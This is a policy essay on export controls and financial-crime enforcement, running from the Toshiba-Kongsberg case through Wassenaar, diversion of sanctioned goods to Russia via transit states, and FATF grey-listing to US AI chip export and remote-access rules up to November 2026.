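In 1983 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union a computer-controlled milling machine that was far more capable than its export papers stated. The buyer was a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Tech Monitor put the whole contract at less than $18 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* explains that machines of this kind could cut smoother propellers, which made submarines quieter and harder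 to track.

Stricter licensing in Washington or London could not have stopped the sale, because the export papers described a simpler machine and the other members never received a request for an exception that they could refuse. American officials later blamed the structure of Japan's system. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1988 that the ministry that dominated enforcement was mainly responsible for promoting trade. An inquiry commissioned by Toshiba itself found that records had been burned and whistle-blowers silenced inside the subsidiary (Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*).

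Norwegian police found that the problem went well beyond one Japanese company. Over ten years, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines along with Kongsberg controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Poor supervision in Norway, a small CoCom member, had helped exporters in several larger member countries break the embargo.

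The Pentagon claimed that the Toshiba machines had helped Soviet submarines escape detection. That is hard to verify from outside, since a submarine's quietness depends on more than its propeller. But a machine tool can do a lot of damage for its price because it lasts for years, and once it arrives, the buyer may need only spare parts. Missiles use up their electronic components when they are fired, so the factory must keep buying more. Each new order gives investigators another chance to notice.

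Norway admitted the violations in early 1987, and Japan did so by July (CIA's *The Toshiba Case*). The United States then worked with both governments to strengthen their controls. CoCom itself could not penalize either member.

### Wassenaar's list without a target

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, and its members kept their control list until they had a successor, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a supplier group for conventional weapons and dual-use goods, replaced it in 1996. Russia, formerly CoCom's main target, was a founding member. India joined in 2017, bringing the membership to 42, and China is still not a member.

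Wassenaar's founding document states that the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states. The members agree on common lists of controlled goods, but each government decides for itself which buyers may have them. A member that refuses to sell a dual-use item informs the others. If another member then approves essentially the same sale within three years, it should report that too. The other members can object, but they have no veto like the one CoCom's members held over sales of embargoed goods.

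The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any member can block a change to its control lists. This gives Russia a say over controls that most other members now want to use against it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments complained that it was obstructing updates, and several began adopting new controls outside the group. Britain, France, Japan and the United States, among others, introduced closely matching national rules on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The American rule, published in September 2024, also waived the licence requirement for exporting many of these items to countries with equivalent controls.

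Controls of this kind can keep up with technology better than a list that Russia can veto. But they are politically harder for outside countries to accept because, unlike the Wassenaar list, they do not come from a group that includes both Russia and the United States. China already argues at the UN that supplier groups unfairly restrict peaceful trade.

### A common list of goods to keep from Russia

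The coalition against Russia includes the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Switzerland. Its sanctions cover thousands of products, from aircraft parts to luxury skiwear. To focus enforcement on what the Russian military needs most, the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan drew up a Common High Priority list of 50 types of goods. They based it on components found in Russian weapons in Ukraine and on the equipment needed to make such weapons.

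*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a report from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, describes the list's six tiers. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, which guided weapons need and Russia cannot easily make. Lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, bearings, optical parts, machinery for making electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

The coalition's direct exports of these goods to Russia have practically disappeared. Russia now buys 75 to 85 per cent of them from China, up from 25 to 30 per cent before the war. Some of the remaining trade may involve coalition products. Hong Kong has taken over much of the supply of processors and other integrated circuits, and traders there may be reselling chips made in coalition countries.

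### How economists detect diversion

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so most researchers look for diversion in other countries' trade records. The best-known study, *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023), examines monthly exports from the EU and Britain between 2017 and 2022, product by product. It focuses on exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, which belong to a customs union with Russia and can send it goods with few checks.

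A rise in exports to these countries would prove little on its own, because Kazakhstan might have been growing richer or the whole world might have been buying more pumps. The economists therefore made three comparisons at once: the period after sanctions with the period before, exports to the three countries with exports to the rest of the world, and sanctioned products with other products. Growth in Kazakhstan would also raise its imports of unsanctioned goods, and higher global demand for pumps would raise exports to every destination. Neither could easily explain an extra rise limited to sanctioned goods going to the three countries.

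The economists found that exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries grew by about 30 per cent more than exports of other goods, while direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell about 80 per cent more steeply. Neither trend was visible before March 2022. The new routes took two to four months to develop.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (2024), by the same authors, extended the data to the end of 2023 and added a second test. Every international shipment should appear twice, as an export in the seller's records and as an import in the buyer's. The two figures normally nearly match. In 2022 the three countries recorded far less in imports from Europe than Europe recorded in exports to them. More than $2 billion of goods were missing from their import records that year, and more than $2 billion in 2023. For some engine parts, recorded imports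 fell from 95 per cent of recorded exports in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2022.

Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that 50 to 60 per cent of the suspicious trade through the three countries never reached its declared destination. Much of this trade crosses Russia by land, so many of the goods probably stayed there. The researchers found little sign that exporters were disguising sanctioned products as similar legal ones on a large scale.

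Overall, the diverted trade replaced less than 10 per cent of Europe's lost direct sales of sanctioned goods to Russia. But in more than 450 product categories, extra exports to the three countries made up for over half of the lost direct trade, and for laptops they exceeded it. Some customs categories contain both banned and permitted goods, so part of this trade may have been legal. Official statistics also miss outright smuggling.

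### What Russia still gets, and at what price

Estimates of the total effect differ. *Trade sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records and found that imports of sanctioned products were down 27 per cent through 2023, even counting replacements and indirect routes. Output fell 14 per cent at Russian firms that had relied on those imports, and firms in the military supply chain suffered similar losses.

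The figures for priority goods alone are harder to reconcile. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the total value of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to its pre-war level. But Emlinger and Lefebvre compared 2021 with 2023 in *Working Around Sanctions* (2025) and concluded that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost supply in 73 per cent of priority product categories.

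Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from what each counted. Emlinger and Lefebvre's figure gives a minor component the same weight as a major one and measures volume, so a poor substitute counts as much as the original. Risinger and Hilgenstock add up the exports to Russia that other countries report. They estimate that their data cover 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's imports, but goods diverted to Russia on the way to Kazakhstan are recorded as exports to Kazakhstan, so their total is probably too low. These differences do not resolve the disagreement, because Emlinger and Lefebvre also say that Russia's spending on priority goods rose.

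Both studies find that Russia pays higher prices. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that import prices for priority goods rose by 122 per cent. They attribute most of the general rise in Russian import prices to exporters taking larger profits. According to Risinger and Hilgenstock, the premium Russia pays China reached about 300 per cent in 2025, so a part that costs China's other customers $100 would cost a Russian buyer about $400. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently.

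A higher price may have causes other than sanctions evasion. Russia already paid China more than other customers did in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same products. The premium also did not jump after December 2023, when the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes and warn that the results depend heavily on the calculation method.

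### Pressure on the transit states

The European Union initially let its goods cross Russia on their way to other countries, but it banned this for dual-use goods in February 2023 and for many industrial goods that June. Chupilkin and colleagues found that dual-use goods still went missing in transit after the ban, but less often relative to other products. Diversion was also weaker in goods usually bought with letters of credit, payment guarantees that require banks on both sides to check the customer. Transit bans and bank checks both seem to have helped, but governments were also threatening intermediaries with sanctions at the time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

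Transit states have strong economic reasons to tolerate this trade, and those reasons will remain even if customs officers are better trained. In 2022 the extra trade with advanced economies was worth 8 to 11 per cent of national income in Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic. The Kyrgyz figure rises to as much as 90 per cent when additional imports from China and Turkey are included.

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. Exports of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, according to a report covered in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*. Risinger and Hilgenstock see little sign that coalition goods are passing through Russia's customs union on a large scale, except for network equipment. Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates import so many of these goods from the coalition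 for other purposes that any extra shipments for Russia are hard to spot. KSE Institute's *KSE CHP tracker* (2026) also uses trade data that omit the Emirates. Pressure since 2023 may have limited shipments through Russia's neighbours, but these figures do not show that those shipments have stopped or that less is passing through other places.

### Illustration: a buyer with three transit states

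The numbers in this example are invented. A buyer in a sanctioned country wants a controlled component and can route it through any of three transit states. States A and B each stop 60 per cent of illegal shipments, and State C stops 5 per cent. The buyer knows this and sends everything through State C, so 95 of every 100 shipments arrive.

The three states stop 42 per cent of shipments on average, but this average does not measure the buyer's chances. If States A and B each improve their controls to stop 90 per cent, the average rises to 62 per cent and 95 shipments still arrive. If only State C improves, from 5 to 60 per cent, the average rises slightly less, to 60 per cent, but only 40 shipments arrive.

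| Situation | Average stopped by the three states | Shipments arriving per 100 sent | Shipments arriving if the supplier first stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B stop 60%, C stops 5% | 42% | 95 | 47.5 |
| A and B stop 90%, C stops 5% | 62% | 95 | 47.5 |
| All three stop 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 |

A universal rule must therefore raise enforcement in the weakest states that a buyer could realistically use. If only the stricter states improve, the 56 per cent global score for implementing Resolution 1540 could rise for years without making a trafficker's work any harder. The rule must also adapt quickly. If new routes take two to four months to develop, as they did in 2022, a review every five years will usually find the problem after the trade has moved.

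Even a good minimum does not stop a buyer who can keep reordering. If each state stops 60 per cent of shipments, the buyer needs an average of two and a half attempts for each component that arrives. The controls then raise the price and cause delays, which may matter a great deal for a factory that needs thousands of chips a month but much less for one that needs a single machine tool.

Checks by the supplier change the result because they take place before the buyer chooses a route. Suppose the manufacturer investigates its customers and refuses half of the illegal orders. Even if State C does nothing more, shipments that arrive fall from 95 to 47.5 per 100 attempted orders. This is nearly as good as persuading State C to stop 60 per cent, and it doesn't require State C's cooperation. The calculation assumes that the supplier and the transit state catch different cases. If both notice only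 the clumsiest frauds, the combined effect will be smaller.

The benefit also disappears if the buyer can switch to a manufacturer that doesn't vet its customers. Before the war, Russia bought most of its computer-controlled machine tools and their components from coalition countries, which include the world's leading producers. It now buys them from China at a premium of about 300 per cent. These goods make up the only tier of the priority list in which Russia's imports have increased since the controls began.

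## One financial-crime standard for every country, enforced by published lists

A buyer who diverts goods through a transit state with weak controls still has to pay for them, and most large payments pass through banks. Governments therefore regulate banks partly for the same reason they license exports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, sets a single standard for all countries on money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons programmes. It also publishes the names of countries that fall short, which the Resolution 1540 committee has never done.

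### The standard and the evaluations

The G7 governments founded FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Its members at first rejected the idea of a blacklist. FATF now has about 40 members, mostly large economies. Nine regional bodies bring in most other countries, so the network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, including territories such as the British Virgin Islands.

The standard consists of 40 Recommendations. Under them, governments should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify the real owners behind their customers, and set up an office to receive reports of suspicious payments. They should also freeze the assets of people and companies on UN sanctions lists, including those for North Korea and Iran. The Recommendations are not a treaty, and no court can enforce them.

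Officials from other countries evaluate each country, often with staff from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They read its laws, then visit to find out whether banks, police and prosecutors use them. They grade the laws and the results separately, rating results from high to low effectiveness. FATF's members discuss the report before publishing it. In the current round, FATF (2026) gives more weight to results, and each country gets a list of key reforms to complete within three years. FATF's own members are evaluated in the same way, and in October 2026 they adopted reports on Mexico and the United States.

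### How a country enters and leaves the lists

The list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list, works in five steps:

1. A country with a poor evaluation normally has about a year to fix the worst problems.
2. If serious gaps remain, its government makes a political commitment to an action plan with deadlines, and FATF adds the country to the list.
3. The country reports its progress to FATF, whose members meet three times a year.
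4. Once FATF judges the plan substantially complete, a team visits to confirm that the reforms have started and that the government will keep them going.
5. After a successful visit, FATF removes the country.

Algeria went through steps 2 to 5 in twenty months, and Bulgaria took three years. Syria and Yemen have been stuck at the fourth step since June 2014, when FATF found that both had addressed their plans on paper. FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains that the security situation has prevented visits to either country. A compulsory visit guards well against laws that exist only on paper, but it can keep a country on the list because of problems its finance ministry cannot fix.

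FATF puts countries with more serious failings on a second list, the black list. In the most serious cases, it asks other governments to apply countermeasures. For North Korea, these include closing correspondent accounts, which a bank holds at a bank in another country to make payments there. The table shows both lists after the October 2026 meeting. At that meeting, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

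| List | Countries and territories | What FATF asks of other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Restrict financial ties |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Make banks carry out extra checks, in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take FATF's findings into account when assessing risk |

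Myanmar could face countermeasures if it makes no further progress by FATF's February 2027 meeting. Vietnam missed its last deadlines in May 2025, and FATF will consider next steps at the same meeting.

The standard applies to every country, but the lists work like a status-based rule. Any country that fails its evaluation can be placed on the grey list, and it can get off the list by completing its action plan.

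### How an advisory list reaches a bank

FATF cannot fine a bank or close an account, so its lists take effect through national regulators and the banks' own decisions. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that after the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau advised American banks to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies. The banks' legal duties come from American law, which does not require extra checks on every customer with a link to a grey-listed country.

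FATF says that it does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, but a grey-listing can still lead the EU to require them by law. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, which largely follows FATF's, and EU banks must apply extra checks to business involving those countries. In one update the Commission added Monaco, Kenya, Lebanon and seven others and removed eight, including Panama and the United Arab Emirates (The Brussels Times' *Money laundering*).

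A bank may also react to a listing when no law requires it to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a New York bank earns $40,000 a year from a small foreign bank's correspondent account and spends $30,000 checking its payments. If grey-listing adds $20,000 to the cost of those checks, the account loses money and the New York bank has a reason to close it. Honest importers in the listed country then find it harder to pay their suppliers in dollars, and they complain to their government. Political scientists call this pressure market enforcement.

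### Does listing change laws or move money?

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) tested this explanation using laws that make terrorist financing a crime. It found that listing significantly increased the number of states with such laws, and that international banks moved resources away from listed states. Thailand fits the pattern. FATF moved the country to a harsher list in February 2012, its parliament passed a terrorist-financing law about a year later, and FATF ended its monitoring in June 2013.

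*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by the IMF economists Kida and Paetzold, gives the largest published estimate of the financial cost. It covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, and estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, which would be $3.8 billion for an economy of $50 billion. Countries on the grey list often have other problems that deter investors, so the economists used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political factors to control for.

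Other researchers doubt that the lists affect financial flows at all. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reported results that cast doubt on the market explanation. A later test of the same idea, using a more complete record of listings, found no statistically significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. The test controlled for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

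That research also found two reasons why the lists might influence banks' choice of clients less than expected. Banks have to consult dozens of other lists, some of which conflict with FATF's. They also buy risk profiles of individual customers from specialist companies, and these are more useful than a general warning about a customer's country.

Capital flows to small economies vary so much that such a test could easily miss a modest effect. An effect of 7.6 per cent of GDP should be much harder to miss, so the IMF estimate is probably too high, or reflects other problems that the control variables did not capture. Both sides can still accept Morse's finding about laws, because a government that expects to lose investment has a reason to legislate whether or not investors would have left. If the fear is exaggerated, though, the lists could lose influence as finance ministries learn how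 little investment a listing drives away.

### Laws passed and laws that work

Countries have found it easier to pass laws that meet FATF's standard than to make them work. A 2022 FATF review found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the 120 countries FATF had assessed received one of the two lowest grades for how well banks and other businesses prevented financial crime.

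The poorest countries do worst in FATF's assessments. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the results assessed in the least developed countries had received the lowest grade (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). Morse's study measured whether countries adopted laws, so it cannot show that listing improves results in courts or banks.

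Unlike the 1540 Committee, FATF can at least measure this gap, because its evaluators visit every country and grade its results. Action plans also include targets for results, such as more investigations and prosecutions of money laundering in Kenya's plan. A government could meet such a target by prosecuting many minor cases, so the number of prosecutions is a better measure of effort than of reduced crime.

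### The Security Council's two rules on terrorist money

The Security Council applies both a universal rule and a list of names to terrorist financing. Resolution 1267, from October 1999, ordered states to freeze the assets of the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. The Council later extended the measures to al-Qaida and Islamic State, and the list now covers people and groups wherever they are. Resolution 1373, adopted under Chapter VII in September 2001, obliges every state to criminalise terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them safe haven, without naming any person or group.

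Each resolution supplies what the other lacks. A list of names is of little use to a country that has no law for freezing accounts. Without a list, a country that has such a law must decide for itself who is a terrorist, and Resolution 1373 does not define the word. Governments have decided this differently, and FATF still wants Iran to remove exceptions from its law against terrorist financing.

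The UN and FATF also supervise countries differently. Staff of the Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate visit countries, with the government's consent, to assess how they carry out Resolution 1373. In 2025 they went to Austria, Cameroon, Chad, Hungary, Malta, Norway and Somalia, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). They do not publish a list of the worst performers. FATF has largely filled that gap by grading countries on whether they criminalise terrorist financing and freeze the assets of people named by the UN.

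The list under Resolution 1267 needs constant updating. In February 2026, Denmark's representative, who chaired the committee that manages the list, warned that it risked becoming ineffective if it didn't include current terrorist leaders. At the same meeting, Pakistan asked the Council to add the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that had killed 48 civilians the previous weekend. Any committee member can block such a request.

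Naming people also raises questions of fairness that a general rule avoids. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled an EU measure freezing the assets of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Abdullah Kadi, because he had been given no chance to answer the evidence against him. The following year the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

### A small club, poor countries and closed accounts

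About 40 members write rules for more than 200 jurisdictions, which critics consider illegitimate. FATF has responded partly by inviting others to take part. FATF (2026) announced that Jamaica and Nigeria attended the June 2026 meeting under their own flags, and that a new strategy group includes the chairs of the regional bodies. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand followed as guests in October, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). All five guests had once been on the grey list. They can now speak at meetings, but the members still make the decisions.

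Members of the Financial Action Task Force have put one another on the grey list, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. But none of the largest economies has ever been listed, and politics still limits whom the members will name. They suspended Russia's membership in 2023 and have kept it suspended, but they have not agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it.

Poor countries have fewer trained supervisors and prosecutors, and working on an action plan takes them away from other work. Haiti, for example, must improve its oversight of businesses during what FATF describes as a challenging social, economic and security situation. In 2024, FATF changed its selection rules to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time to improve before a listing. In October 2026 it also agreed to tailor evaluations to countries with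 little capacity. These changes should reduce the burden, though several very poor countries remain on the list.

Banks may also respond to a listing by dropping all their customers in a country or region, which regulators call de-risking. The Bank for International Settlements, a forum of central banks, counted about a fifth fewer active correspondent banks worldwide in 2018 than in 2011. FATF's lists can explain only part of that decline, since heavy fines and low profits also led banks to close accounts. FATF says its standard does not call for cutting off whole classes of customers. It tells governments to protect humanitarian aid and money sent home by migrants, and in June 2026 it added a humanitarian exemption to its rule on freezing terrorist assets.

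Those instructions are hard to reconcile with the theory that the lists work through banks. If finance ministries pass laws because banks might leave, some banks must occasionally leave for the threat to stay credible. The critics' case has a similar problem, because if the studies that find no effect on capital flows are right, the lists probably do less harm than critics fear, at least to economies as a whole. But a few closed accounts can still do serious damage on a small island without showing up in a worldwide average.

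### Could the 1540 Committee publish such a list?

Morse argues that public ratings create market pressure when outsiders trust the assessor and the rated countries compete for capital. FATF's record suggests that a government must also know what it has to do to get off the list, and must stand to lose more from being listed than it gains from weak controls. The United Arab Emirates, a financial and re-export centre with a great deal to lose, left the grey list in under two years. North Korea has been on the black list for well over a decade and has fixed little. Iran has ratified two conventions that FATF asked for, though with reservations that FATF considers too broad, and has not addressed most of its 2016 action plan.

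The 1540 Committee meets few of these conditions, since its experts can't visit a country uninvited or set a government's priorities. It also works by consensus, so Russia, China or the United States could each protect a friendly government from being named. FATF works by consensus too, but its members have agreed on evaluation grades and procedures that make it awkward to defend a country with bad results. The 1540 Committee would need graded evaluations and regular visits before a list of failing countries could be credible.

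Even a credible list would need someone to act on it. Exporters, insurers and shipping companies could charge more or ask more questions when goods pass through a listed port, but no international standard requires them to. Weak controls can also be profitable. As a share of national income, the extra trade that reached Armenia and the Kyrgyz Republic in 2022 slightly exceeded even the IMF economists' estimate of the cost of grey-listing. The comparison is rough, since much of the value of re-exported goods goes to the original seller, but it suggests that a mild warning would not be enough to make a country in that position tighten its controls.

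A list could also reduce the acceptance that Resolution 1540 has gained by not labelling any state. The resolution bans financing the weapons activities of non-state actors, and FATF's evaluators already grade countries on laws and bank supervision relevant to this ban. The committee could avoid part of the problem by having its experts record those grades in the matrix, without judging any country themselves. Nobody produces comparable grades for ports and export licensing. A group of exporting states could start doing so without a vote in the Security Council, but it would face the same complaint as FATF, that a small club is judging everyone else.

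## United States controls on AI chips, 2022 to November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already judges how well other countries control their trade in AI chips. In November 2026 it named five countries from which it thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted. BIS has restricted sales of advanced AI processors since October 2022, beginning with a rule aimed at China that it later extended to countries that might pass chips on. It then adopted a worldwide licence requirement, but abandoned it two days before companies had to comply. Its newest rule covers renting chips as well as buying them.

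### Why American law covers chips made abroad

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, and other firms build them into servers. The United States controls these goods through its foreign direct product rule, which can apply US export law to an item made abroad if American technology or software was used to make it. National Law Review (2026) notes that the version for advanced chips applies worldwide, and that a chip remains covered after a foreign company puts it into a server. A Singapore firm selling a Taiwanese-built server to a Malaysian data centre may therefore need US permission, even though the server has never been in the United States.

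BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score.

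### From China to the countries around it

The October 2022 rule restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Bureau of Industry and Security officials later said its purpose was to limit China's ability both to buy such chips and to manufacture them.

The first rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on computing power and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same computing power. These sales were legal and showed how easily a company can design a product to fall just below a published limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test. A data centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more, less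 than a third of the H100's score. The rule also covered some weaker chips that had high computing power for their area.

The 2023 rule also covered more countries (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). BIS defined them using existing groups of countries that raised national security or missile concerns, or were under a US arms embargo. This last group, Country Group D:5, includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS included many of the other countries because it was worried that they would pass chips on to China. By 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

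The 2023 rule also included a headquarters test, which mattered more for later designs. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, even when those companies operate elsewhere. The rule therefore covered a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany but not a German firm there. Exporters later became unsure whether this requirement was still in force, and BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that it was. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the uncertainty to the withdrawal of the worldwide rule that followed the 2023 rule.

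### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted destinations into three tiers that determined how easily a buyer could get a licence.

The top tier had 18 members, according to Khaleej Times. Ten belonged to the European Union, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and the others were Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain and Norway. They faced no cap on chip imports. The arms-embargoed countries and Macau remained cut off. Most of the rest of the world was in the middle tier, where each country could import chips with a combined 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP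 each.

The cap was looser than it looked, because several kinds of purchase did not count towards it:

- A buyer could order the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s by notifying the US government, without a licence. Most orders from universities and hospitals were smaller than this.
- Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could qualify for a general authorisation to build data centres in middle-tier countries.
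- A company based in a middle-tier country could apply for a national authorisation, which allowed it about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the country cap.

A firm had to meet security conditions to get a company authorisation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the aim was to give the largest chip clusters to companies and destinations willing to accept such conditions. The rule therefore combined all three designs, with a worldwide licence requirement, tiers that named countries, and status-based company authorisations. But a middle-tier country could not join the top tier simply by meeting a published standard, so Washington decided which countries got the most valuable status. The top tier left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, which put Poland, an American military ally, under the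 same cap as countries with no such ties.

The AI Diffusion Rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, and the rule set security standards for storing them. A related provision extended American control to some models trained abroad on American chips. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone could already download them.

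### Withdrawn before anyone had to obey it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a simpler one. BIS also complained that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions research.

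A press release can't repeal a regulation, so the AI Diffusion Rule stayed on the books until November 2026, eighteen months after the government stopped defending it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the announcement was a rule that Congress could review. The law firm Pillsbury described companies judging for themselves how risky it was to ignore the regulation's text. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)).

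Nobody ever had to comply with the tiers, so there is no evidence about whether they would have worked. Supporters expected the caps to push data centre companies to apply for authorisations, which would have shown American officials who was using the chips. Nobody knows how many would have applied, or whether officials could have checked them. The exemption for small orders might have been a serious weakness. Thirty front companies in one country, each ordering 1,700 H100s, could together have bought slightly more than the country's cap, though BIS might have noticed this pattern in the notifications.

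Critics' predictions are equally untested. Capped countries might have bought Chinese chips, built fewer data centres, or negotiated better terms with Washington. The only direct evidence is that industry and several allied governments protested before the compliance date. The tiers therefore offended governments whose support the United States wanted, but those governments might still have helped to enforce the rule, as some CoCom members did with embargo lists they thought too long.

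### Selling some chips to China and opening the door to the Emirates

Over the following year the United States relaxed two of its country-specific controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, eased the policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse these sales, but it would now judge each application separately if certain conditions were met, such as the chip being on sale in the United States. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more memory, and it is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained off limits.

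The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that the move to case-by-case review allowed limited H200 shipments to China during 2026. The revised policy is better evidence of what Washington was willing to consider than of how much computing power China gained, because BIS can approve many applications or hardly any without changing the regulation, and buyers may not want the chips on the terms offered.

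In July 2026 the Commerce Department eased controls on the United Arab Emirates. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that the change would allow the Emirati government to obtain a wide range of sensitive technology, including AI chips, without a licence. The 2023 controls had covered the Emirates, among other destinations, because goods sent there might be re-exported. By 2026 the country had become a major partner for American AI companies.

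### The rule of November 2026, step by step

Both changes concerned who could receive a chip and did not address remote access, in which a customer uses chips in someone else's data centre over a network. A Chinese company that could not buy Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* to restrict this. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, some official texts now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the rule covers the same kinds of chips.

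The main control works as follows:

1. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips or servers are going to a data centre abroad that gives companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. The company's location does not matter if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places.
2. The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to say, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.
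3. BIS decides each licence application case by case.
4. After delivery, the data centre must get its own authorisation before it crosses the threshold, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
5. A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence, which runs to 17 February 2027.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals roughly 750 H100s or H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives it as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two figures agree if each newer chip scores about 36,000 TPP, more than twice as much as an H100.

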